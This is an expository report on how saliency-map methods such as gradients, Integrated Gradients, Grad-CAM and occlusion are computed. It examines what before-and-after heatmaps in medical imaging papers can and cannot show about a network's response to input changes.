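# Saliency maps as evidence of how neural networks respond to changes in input

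## What a saliency map is and what it is used to show

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an image that scores each part of a neural network's input by its supposed importance for the network's output. The input is usually a picture, and software draws the scores over it in colour, most often with red for the highest scores. Saliency maps are the most widely used way of explaining AI output in radiology, according to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026). On a chest CT, for example, a saliency map might show a radiologist a warm-coloured patch over a suspected nodule.

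A trained network outputs a number without any reasons for it, so researchers and clinicians use a saliency map to check which part of the image the number came from. Many also compare maps from before and after a change to the image to argue that the network responds to the changes it should and to no others. How well a map supports that argument depends on what its colours measure, which differs a good deal between methods.

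Most of the methods date from 2013 to 2017. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed gradient maps for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015; conference version 2016) introduced class activation maps, which worked only for networks with one kind of final layer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017) removed that restriction and is now the best-known method.

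### From X-ray to probability

Take a network trained to detect pneumonia. Its input $x$ is a greyscale chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, in other words a list of 50,176 brightness values. The network passes these values through a series of layers, and the last layer returns a single number, the class score or logit $S(x)$, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A fixed function then squeezes the score into a probability:

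$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-S}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of 5 gives about 0.99. A network that distinguishes many classes has one score $S_c$ for each class $c$.

The network has convolutional layers between the pixels and the score. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. One filter's responses form a feature map, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a map of where one visual pattern is present. In the pneumonia network, one feature map might have high values wherever the lung looks hazy, and another along the ribs. Feature maps shrink from layer to layer, and in common networks the last ones measure only 7 × 7 or 14 × 14.

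The last quantity needed is the gradient. For pixel $i$ it is $\partial S/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 50,176 gradients in one backward pass.

Most methods start from the score rather than the probability. Simonyan and colleagues explain that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. Birchfield's textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also uses the raw score. For a network with a single disease output, the choice matters little, since the gradient of $p$ equals the gradient of $S$ multiplied by $p(1-p)$. That factor is the same for every pixel, so it drops out when software rescales the map for display.

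### How each method computes its map

The simplest map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A gradient saliency map marks the pixels where a tiny change would move the network's score the most. Simonyan and colleagues justify it with a linear model, $S = w \cdot x + b$, in which the size of each weight $w_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest value across the three colour channels. Medical researchers use the same formula; the review *Weak Localization of Radiographic Manifestations in Pulmonary Tuberculosis from Chest X-ray* gives it for a tuberculosis classifier. The approximation holds only near the original image. Removing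 a whole opacity from a lung is a large change, so the gradient at the original image may not predict its effect.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the brightness of its pixel:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, the gradient times the pixel value is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score, and in a deep network it is an estimate of that contribution. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a side effect of this multiplication with a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight the ball, however much the classification depends on it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a pocket of air beside a collapsed lung would also get almost no colour.

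A gradient can also be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Once an opacity is dense enough, making it slightly denser may leave the score where it is, although removing it would bring the score down. The technical term is saturation, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to deal with it. Their method needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of any evidence. It gradually turns the baseline into the real image and adds up the gradients along the way:

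$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Each value is the pixel's share of the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, and the shares add up to that difference. The original formula uses an output between 0 and 1, but it also works for a score. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

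*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines a baseline as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero. For photographs this is usually a black image, but it can also be a blurred copy, an average image or a sample of training images, and the choice affects the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with a model that multiplies two features, $f = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes half of the output to each feature, but with the baseline (1, 0) it attributes all of the output to the second. Both attributions explain the same prediction, and each is correct for its baseline.

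SmoothGrad tackles a different nuisance. Raw gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that no human could tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times over and average the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} M(x + g_m), \qquad g_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of an image and averages their gradients to estimate the typical gradient near that image. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the brightness range and reports little further change beyond 50 copies. The name SmoothGrad is used both for averaging the gradients with their signs and for averaging their absolute values. Sarpong and Commey point out that only the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the model.

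Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Many networks contain ReLU units, which let positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. Let $X$ be the value that entered such a unit on the way forward and $R$ the signal that arrives at it on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on if $X$ was positive. An older method, the deconvolutional network, passes it on if $R$ is positive. Guided backpropagation demands both:

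$$R_{\text{passed on}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}(X > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* as the gradient with its negative entries set to zero at every ReLU. The map highlights the pixels that contribute to the score through chains of entirely positive signals. It looks crisp, but it is not the gradient of the network's score.

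The class activation map starts from the other end, with the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues used, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the averages of these feature maps. Applying the same weights $w_k^c$ to the maps before averaging gives a heatmap, $\sum_k w_k^c A^k$. Grad-CAM obtains the weights from gradients instead, so it also works for networks built in other ways. It first averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions of each feature map, and then adds up the maps:

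$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The map has high values where the network detects patterns that, on average, raise the score for class $c$. The final ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a region that lowers the pneumonia score looks the same as a region that has no effect on it.

Occlusion does without gradients. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for convolutional networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). One covers a patch $P$ of the image, runs the network again, and records the drop:

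$$\phi_P = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } P \text{ covered})$$

Each value is how much the output falls when that patch is covered, and a negative value means that the output rises. This is the only method here that measures the response to a large change in the input. It is slow. Moving a 16-pixel patch across the example X-ray in steps of 8 pixels takes 729 runs of the network. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, which records changes in a lung cancer model's malignancy score, calls the approach feasible because the experiment involved only 20 images. The patch also needs a fill (grey, black or a blur), which serves as a baseline.

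Transformers, a newer type of network, cut the image into patches and repeatedly update the description of each patch with information from the others. Attention weights determine how much each patch draws from every other one, and many authors display these weights as a heatmap. A common version, attention rollout, multiplies the weight matrices $A^{(\ell)}$ of all $L$ layers:

$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

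The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the part of each description that skips the attention step. The result estimates how much each patch contributes, through attention alone, to the final description that the network classifies. The formula doesn't use class scores, so a network that detects both pneumonia and fractures produces the same attention map for both.

| Method | Reference input | Resolution of the computed map |
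|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | one value per pixel |
| Gradient times input | zero, by implication | one value per pixel |
| Integrated Gradients | a baseline that the user picks | one value per pixel |
| SmoothGrad | none, but a noise level | one value per pixel |
| Guided backpropagation | none | one value per pixel |
| Class activation map, Grad-CAM | none | the grid of a late layer, often 7 × 7 or 14 × 14, then enlarged |
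| Occlusion | a filling for the covered patch | depends on patch size and step |
| Attention maps | none | one value per image patch, then enlarged |

Grad-CAM is very common, and its maps have to be enlarged to cover the image. A 14 × 14 map holds 196 numbers, one for each block of 16 × 16 pixels in the example X-ray, so a nodule ten pixels wide can fit inside a single block. Software enlarges the map by interpolation, which fills the gaps with intermediate values. The soft outline of a Grad-CAM blob comes from this interpolation.

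Colouring a map involves further choices. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of a map almost black, so they cap values at the 99th percentile. A map can show absolute values or use different colours for positive and negative values. Most software also rescales each map to a fixed range. Adebayo and colleagues note that this usually hides the sum of the attributions in Integrated Gradients, which is meaningful. Rescaling can be a bigger problem when comparing maps from before and after an edit. If an edit to the X-ray halves every gradient and the software stretches both maps to full range, the two pictures are identical.

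### The claim about changes in the input

Medical studies typically interpret saliency maps one image at a time. *Development and external validation of a mixed-effects deep learning model*, on diagnosing COVID-19 from CT, presents saliency maps as a visual check and concludes from four patients that "the model correctly identifies the diseased areas of the scans". This report examines a stronger claim, that a map shows whether the model's response follows changes in the input. Suppose someone erases the opacity from the example X-ray, the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.91 to 0.15, and the red patch over the opacity vanishes. This looks like proof that the network was using the opacity. If brightening the whole image a little changes neither the probability nor the map, that looks like proof that brightness is irrelevant to the network.

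These two inferences rest on different properties of the map. Map sensitivity means that the map changes when the model's prediction changes, and map robustness means that it stays the same when the prediction and the content of the image stay the same. Researchers in radiology AI have proposed that a trustworthy map must have both. Neither is much use alone, because random noise generated afresh for every image would be perfectly sensitive, and a single picture of lungs used as the map for every X-ray would be perfectly robust.

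The term "sensitivity" has several meanings. Doctors use it for the share of sick patients whom a test detects, Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a mathematical axiom, and Smilkov and colleagues call saliency maps "sensitivity maps". "Robustness" also varies in meaning. The systematic review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* defines it as the stability of an explanation under variations in the input, and one measure it lists is the distance between the maps for an original and a noisy image. That measure leaves out the model's prediction. If the noise changed the prediction, a map that changed with it would count as fragile, even though map sensitivity requires the map to change in that case.

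Readers of a heatmap instinctively judge whether the colour sits in a sensible place, which is different from both of these properties. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* distinguishes plausibility, the agreement of an explanation with clinical expectations, from faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the model's computation. If the pneumonia network has learned to rely on a text marker in the corner of the film, a map that highlights the marker is faithful but implausible, while a map that highlights the opacity is plausible but unfaithful. The second error is more dangerous because nobody can tell such a map from a good one by looking at it.

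Faithfulness comes in degrees. Selvaraju and colleagues define it as the ability to accurately explain the function that the model learned, and they remark that a fully faithful explanation would be a description of the entire model, which no one could understand. Any heatmap is a summary, so it leaves something out. Map sensitivity and map robustness are useful partly because researchers can test them without having to judge where the disease is.

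A before-and-after pair can turn out in four ways. For each, the table gives the inference a reader would naturally draw and another explanation for the same pair of pictures.

| Prediction | Map | Natural inference | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes | changes | The model responded to the edit, and the map shows where. | The map changed because the pixels did, whatever the model used. |
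| changes | stays the same | The map has missed what moved the model. | The map shows a quantity that the edit did not affect, or belongs to a class that the model no longer predicts. |
| stays the same | changes | The map is unstable. | The model reached the same answer from different evidence. |
| stays the same | stays the same | The model does not depend on what changed. | The map is too coarse, or too heavily rescaled, to register the change. |

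Change in a network's output is a matter of degree. If the threshold is 0.5, a fall in probability from 0.91 to 0.55 leaves the label "pneumonia" in place, so an author who looks only at labels would wrongly record the output as unchanged.

The row in which the prediction changes and the map does not is the hardest to interpret. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues added noise, too faint to see, to a photograph of a dog and a cat, which made a network classify it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the breed of the dog, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues count as robustness to adversarial noise. Under the definitions above, it is closer to a failure of map sensitivity, because the model's response had collapsed and the maps did not show it.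 However, these maps were for classes that the network had just rejected. A map for "airliner" would show which regions supported the new prediction, so a before-and-after pair means little unless its caption names the class used for each map.

A saliency map can be accurate even if it stays the same when the input changes. In a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector $w$ for every image, so the predicted probability may change from 0.9 to 0.1 between two X-rays while the gradient map remains identical and correct. A map of gradient times input would differ between the same two images. An unchanged gradient map therefore does not prove that the calculation is faulty, but it is poor evidence about whether the model responded.

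If a saliency map changes while the prediction stays the same, whether that is a fault depends on whether the content of the image changed. If an opacity moves from the left lung to the right, the predicted probability of pneumonia may well stay at 0.91, but the highlighted region should move with the opacity. Map robustness requires a stable map only when both the prediction and the content stay the same, as with faint noise or a slight shift in brightness.

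## Before-and-after heatmaps in clinical papers

Doctors with no radiologist at hand often photograph an X-ray on a computer screen and send the picture to a colleague. In *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021) tested whether a neural network could read such photographs. They trained a network on about 248,000 digital chest X-rays and measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores an X-ray with a given finding above one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Averaged over six findings, the AUROC was 0.86 on digital X-rays and 0.77 on smartphone photographs of them. They then trained a second, recalibrated version on X-rays with simulated blur, overexposure, screen patterns and other photographic defects, and it reached 0.84 on the real photographs.

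Kuo and colleagues illustrate the difference with Grad-CAM maps for one patient with consolidation, a region of lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air. On the digital X-ray, both models' maps mark the opacity in the right lower lobe. On the photograph, the recalibrated model's map still marks the opacity, but the original model's map marks the right collarbone. Kuo and colleagues conclude that photographic noise distracted the original model, and present the figure as "visually showing" the recalibrated model's stability.

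The paper has much better evidence of stability than this figure, and that evidence doesn't depend on heatmaps. A physician photographed the same 202 X-rays with ten combinations of phone, monitor and lighting, producing 2,020 photographs. Kuo and colleagues then computed the intraclass correlation of each model's outputs, which is close to 1 if a model gives nearly the same output for an X-ray in all ten photographs. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.39 to 0.77 for the original model and 0.85 to 0.93 for the recalibrated one.

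The heatmaps also imply that the original model used the collarbone to detect consolidation. This is hard to assess because neither the caption nor the text gives the predicted probabilities. If the original model's probability of consolidation fell sharply on the photograph, the map is for a finding that the model no longer reported, and rescaling may have turned faint remaining values bright red. If the probability stayed high, either the model reached the same answer from a different part of the image or the map is unstable. An unstable map is the only one of these faults that doesn't concern the model.

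In the figure, the two models' maps agreed on the digital X-ray, although one model lost much of its accuracy on photographs. That model's map was well placed on the clean image and did not reveal this weakness.

### Tumour cells and invisible noise

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion by attacking a model. They trained a network to detect tumour cells in small images of breast tissue. It had an accuracy of 89 per cent and an AUROC of 0.96, and its gradient maps highlighted the tumour cells. Foote and colleagues remark that such results would normally be enough to call the model suitable.

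They then changed the pixels step by step in the direction that increased the model's error. Every attack succeeded, even when each pixel could change by only the smallest possible amount. A single noise pattern, computed from the training images and added to new ones, also reversed the output for 319 of 376 tumour images that the model had classified correctly. A pathologist viewed 20 tumour images and their altered versions twice, and recognised 17 of the originals the first time, 18 the second time, and 18 of the altered versions both times.

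The maps changed with the predictions, as they should by the definition of map sensitivity. When an attack made the model miss a tumour, the highlighted area moved away from the tumour cells, and when an attack made it report a tumour in healthy tissue, the area moved towards the non-tumour cells. But Foote and colleagues say that convincing saliency maps are not sufficient evidence that a model has learned robust features.

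The heatmaps from before the attack looked right, but the model must also have been using fine pixel patterns that no pathologist relies on, or invisible noise could not have reversed its output. A heatmap shows which part of an image affected the output, but not which property of that part. The shape of a tumour cell's nucleus and a faint texture in the same pixels would produce the same red patch. A reader who sees the patch over the nucleus naturally assumes that the model used its shape.

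The maps from after the attack do not show the cause either. The added noise reversed the output, but the maps highlight cells that were already in the image. Foote and colleagues also do not state whether they computed the maps from the score for "tumour" or for "no tumour". If the software used the score for whichever class the network predicted, part of the difference between the before and after maps may come from the switch between scores.

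This is also relevant to the smartphone figure, in which the recalibrated model's map stayed on the lesion under the kind of noise Kuo and colleagues had prepared the model for. That is useful to know for photographs, but it is not evidence of how the model responds to other changes, especially those designed to do harm.

### How papers choose their examples

Most papers that use heatmaps only display them. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers, mostly from general computer-vision venues, that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers. Of these, 135 used the maps only as illustration, and just 17 used them for quantitative analysis or evaluation. When a few pictures are all the evidence, its strength depends heavily on who chose them and how.

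Sometimes the order of the test set, rather than deliberate choice, largely determines which examples a paper shows. In *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026) trained a network to classify cross-sectional retinal scans as normal or as showing one of three diseases. For the heatmaps, they took four correct and four incorrect predictions from the first ten batches of test images. Because the test set was sorted by class, all eight scans showed choroidal neovascularisation, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Sherifi and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their interpretation to that disease.

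The sample is unrepresentative even within that disease. The network misclassified 268 scans of the disease, labelling 176 as drusen (small deposits under the retina) and 89 as diabetic macular oedema, yet three of the four errors in the figure were labelled macular oedema and only one drusen. Sherifi and colleagues observe that the maps look less focused for the errors than for the correct predictions. But the correct examples had probabilities between 0.89 and 0.96, while three of the four errors had probabilities between 0.54 and 0.73. The less focused maps may therefore be associated with low confidence rather than with error.

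A deliberate rule for choosing which heatmaps to show can be worse than an accidental one. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (Monfared, Gharib and colleagues, 2026) shows maps for the eight cancers with the highest predicted probability and the eight normal images with the lowest. The test set had only 33 images, so the paper could have included maps for all of them. The network made three errors on this set (one missed cancer and two false alarms), and the selection rule excludes all three. The maps for the cancers concentrate on the "central prostate and pelvic region", which Monfared and colleagues take as evidence that the model learned clinically relevant features rather than spurious ones.

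The same paper notes that most clinically significant prostate cancers arise in the peripheral zone, the outer part of the gland, so a map centred on the prostate is weak evidence that the model found the tumour. When Monfared and colleagues tested the network on 142 MRI slices from another dataset, its AUROC was 0.494, no better than guessing. Plausible heatmaps can therefore come from a model whose skill disappears on images from other scanners. The result does not prove that the network relied on something irrelevant, since the two datasets also differ in format and labelling.

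*Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (Dahes, 2025) compares three networks that classify mammograms as normal, benign or malignant. It shows maps for the most serious mistakes as well as for confident correct predictions. One network, a version of ConvNeXt-Tiny, classified some malignant cases as normal with high confidence, and its maps for them had "no relevant activation at all". Dahes calls this blindness and says it explains the failure.

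I would expect a blank map in several other situations, however.

Grad-CAM does not show regions that lower the score being mapped, and the tumour may have been such a region. If the maps were for the class "normal", a good map should be blank over the tumour. Another of the networks, based on InceptionV3, produced maps that covered relevant tissue even when it mistook cancers for benign lesions. Activation over a lesion thus accompanied both right and wrong answers, and Dahes concludes that Grad-CAM shows where a model concentrates but not why it makes its decisions.

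Authors can also choose which diseases to show maps for. In *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection*, McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues (2025) evaluated a lung CT model on 14 tasks but published maps only for cancer prediction. They still write that the maps let them validate that the model uses clinically relevant features. The three test sets used for the figure contained 114 cancers in total, few enough for someone to check every map.

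Other recent papers disclose more about the limits of their maps. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) prints two maps that overlap the metastases next to two poor ones, one of which highlights structures outside the liver. *GreenRFM* (2026), which presents a model for CT and MRI, devotes a figure to failures, such as maps for an enlarged spleen that also cover the liver. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026), on detecting enlarged hearts, warns that Grad-CAM is sensitive to the choice of examples and treats its maps as a source of hypotheses. Readers can't work out a failure rate from these papers, but they can see what some failures look like.

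### Other changes, other pairs

Pairs of maps also appear in studies of altered or synthetic images. *A Deep Learning-Driven Inhalation Injury Grading Assistant Using Bronchoscopy Images* (2025) compares heatmaps for real pictures of burned airways with those for pictures generated by CUT, a method that translates images from one style into another. The highlighted area moves from the openings of the bronchi to their inner walls, where doctors look for injury, and the paper calls this an improved alignment with clinically relevant features. But the pictures also changed. If the generator exaggerated the texture of the walls, the maps would move there even if the network were no better at recognising real injuries. The paper also reports the average brightness of the heatmaps for each grade of injury, which measures how much colour a map contains but not where the colour is.

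Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, added simulated noise to brain CT slices from stroke patients and ran a classifier with and without a denoising step. They include a pair of heatmaps for each of two slices, which they picked afterwards, and state that these establish neither localisation nor cause. Their main finding, that denoising made the classifier worse, came from scoring all 809 test slices and could not have been drawn from the heatmaps. Average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks slices with a lesion above the rest, ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 across noise levels without denoising and from 0.51 to 0.80 with it.

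In a third kind of pair, the image stays the same and the model changes. *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* (2025) compares the diffuse maps of a standard network with the tighter maps of its own model and, from a handful of examples, describes the tighter maps as "consistently and precisely focused" on the lesion. Its model receives the outlined lesion as a second input, so the tight focus largely results from this design and does not establish whether the model classifies lesions for better reasons.

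### What a pair of maps can establish

A pair of heatmaps proves that a pattern occurs at least once. That can be enough to refute a general claim: one map that highlights the collarbone disproves the statement that a model's maps always stay on the lungs. It is far too little to support a general claim, and the reason is partly arithmetic. The main test set of Kuo and colleagues contained 81 X-rays labelled with consolidation. Suppose that the pattern in their figure, where only the original model's map leaves the lesion, occurs in just 5 per cent of such X-rays. The chance that a set of 81 contains at least one example is

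$$1 - 0.95^{81} \approx 0.98$$

so anyone who looked through the set would almost certainly find one. Kuo and colleagues do not say how they chose theirs. The opposite pattern, where only the recalibrated model's map wanders off, might be just as common. To settle the matter, one would count both patterns over all 81 pairs and compare the totals.

Choosing maps at random removes the selection bias, but a small sample can still miss a large share of bad maps. If eight randomly chosen maps all look good, as many as 31 per cent of all the maps could still be bad, because at that rate a sample of eight would contain only good ones about one time in twenty.

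It is feasible to count how often a map highlights the right region. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026), on outlining skin lesions, illustrates its maps with three photographs, one of them obscured by hair, but also checks all 519 validation images. The highest point of the map fell inside the lesion in 510 of them, or 98 per cent. This figure needs a baseline, because photographers usually place a lesion near the middle of the picture, and a dot at the centre of every image might also score well. A peak inside the lesion is also unsurprising because the network's task was to outline the lesion. The prostate maps need the same comparison, since a fixed blob in the middle of each MRI slice would also have covered the central prostate.

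Even a perfect count would not show what caused the change. Photographing the X-ray altered every pixel, so noise across the whole image may have changed both the score and the map, leaving the collarbone as merely the brightest spot. Covering the collarbone in the photograph and running the original model again would test this directly. If the model's probability of consolidation barely changed, it was not relying on the collarbone, even though the map showed that area in red.

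## What the formulas guarantee and what they do not

Whether a red collarbone on a heatmap means that the network relied on the collarbone depends partly on how the software computed the colour. Most heatmap formulas come with a mathematical guarantee, but it often concerns a hypothetical change to the image, such as an infinitely small step away from it or a jump to an all-black picture, rather than the actual change in a before-and-after pair, such as erasing an opacity or photographing a screen.

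### Small steps and large ones

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a function of a single variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output grows with $x$ until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. Suppose that $x$ is the density of an opacity on an X-ray and $f(x)$ is the network's output for pneumonia. For a dense opacity with $x = 2$, the gradient is 0 because the function is flat there. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives

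$$(2 - 0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

since the slope is 1 on the lower half of the path and 0 on the upper half. The two methods seem to contradict each other, but each is right about a different change.

| Density falls from 2 to | Actual fall in output | Fall implied by the gradient | Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
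| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the opacity thins to 1.5, the output does not change, as the gradient implies, and the Integrated Gradients attribution of 1 would be wrong as a forecast. If the opacity disappears, the output falls by exactly 1, matching the attribution. If it thins to 0.5, neither the gradient nor the attribution correctly predicts the change in output.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat the zero gradient as a violation of an axiom. The axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. This makes sense for explaining the difference from the baseline, but it has no bearing on what would happen if the opacity were slightly thinner.

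Flat stretches of this kind also occur in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) dimmed 30 randomly chosen photographs step by step and recorded the activations inside Inception, a network for classifying photographs. Above about 60 per cent of the original brightness, the activations of the deepest layer hardly differed from those for the original image (the cosine distance was below 0.01). The gradient at the original image therefore describes a plateau and can be a poor guide to what happens beyond it. The gradient can also mislead where the function is not completely flat. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, whose gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.03, although the output there is 0.99 higher than at 0.

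Integrated Gradients can fail in the same way when the baseline lies on the same plateau as the input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the example of a ReLU unit that receives −2 and so outputs 0. The gradient is 0, and Integrated Gradients is also 0 if the unit stays off along the whole path from the baseline. Yet a modest change to the input could switch the unit on. The same may happen with an X-ray of clear lungs. The map would be blank for any pattern that the network can detect but that is absent from the image, even though adding the pattern would raise the score.

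For smooth functions, a standard result of calculus limits the error of a forecast based on the gradient. If the gradient never changes faster than at a rate $\beta$, then for any change $\delta$ to the input

$$\big|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\big| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

With $\beta = 2$, a step of length 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.01, but a step of length 1 can give an error of 1. ReLU networks have kinks, where the gradient jumps, so no finite $\beta$ exists for a step that crosses one. The function in the example above has a kink at $x = 1$, and the linear prediction from the gradient is exact up to that point and wrong beyond it.

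Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this into a general question: if someone already knows a model's output for one input, how much can they learn about the model's behaviour on other inputs from an explanation of that output? They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs.

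By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even one with a known limit on its steepness. It becomes informative once there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change. The proof works by bending any given function in a tiny neighbourhood of the input until it has the required gradient. Outputs outside the neighbourhood stay the same, and the neighbourhood can be small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs. In the simplest case, a straight line with microscopic wiggles, the gradient at any one point depends on the wiggle and not on the direction of the line.

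Günther and colleagues prove this for tabular data and leave the consequences for image classifiers to future work. The theorem also covers only what can be inferred from a gradient without further knowledge of the model, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. But anyone who infers from a gradient map how a model will respond to a visible edit is assuming that the model is smooth at that scale, and needs other evidence for that assumption because the map contains none.

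### Colour where there is nothing to find

A gradient can also be large over a part of the image that contains no evidence of the class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset in which each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and the other contains the same meaningless square pattern in every image.

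The gradient maps marked both blocks in networks with ordinary training, but only the digit in networks with adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand deliberately harmful noise. Shah and colleagues attribute the false marks to what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient highlights a place because other images in the dataset have their digit there. They prove that this happens for a simplified version of the dataset and a network with one hidden layer.

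The gradient over the meaningless block is calculated correctly, since a faint stroke added there could well change the score. Similarly, a saliency map of an X-ray may highlight a healthy patch of lung because an opacity there would change the network's output. A clinician who sees the patch in red will probably conclude that the network has detected something there. The better behaviour of adversarially trained networks fits the theorem about gradients that cannot change too fast, as Günther and colleagues point out.

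### What adding up to the right total proves

The technical term for the way the shares in Integrated Gradients add up is completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the change in output when all the pixels are moved to the baseline together, but a single pixel's attribution need not equal the effect of moving that pixel alone. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight path between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, even though setting $x_2$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Similarly, if a network reports a disease only when two signs are present, one of them can have no colour on the map even though the network would not report the disease without it.

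An older method from economics, Shapley-Shubik, attributes half of the output to each variable in this example. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". SHAP, a widely used method, is based on the same idea as Shapley-Shubik. It measures how much the output changes when a feature is added to a set of other features, and averages this over all possible sets. SHAP is also complete, but it uses an average output instead of the output for a single baseline.

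Both methods are also linear. If a model is a weighted sum of two other models, $f = a f_1 + b f_2$, then its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs:

$$\phi(a f_1 + b f_2) = a\,\phi(f_1) + b\,\phi(f_2)$$

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that methods satisfying completeness and linearity can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model behaves near a given input. These two properties are among the axioms Sundararajan and colleagues use to argue for Integrated Gradients.

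The idea of the proof fits into two functions on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{for } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{for } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The function $f$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, while $g$ rises from 0 to 1.5 in the middle and then falls to 1. Both are 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. However, the slope at the input is +1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. If $x$ drops from 1 to 0.9, $f$ falls to 0.9 and $g$ rises to 1.1.

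Suppose a reader has the attribution and must say whether slightly reducing $x$ lowers the output. The correct answer is yes for $f$ and no for $g$, but the attribution is the same for both, so the reader's answer cannot depend on which function produced it. A reader who answers yes with probability $q$ is right about $f$ with probability $q$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - q$. The average accuracy over the two functions is therefore 1/2 for any $q$, the same as tossing a coin.

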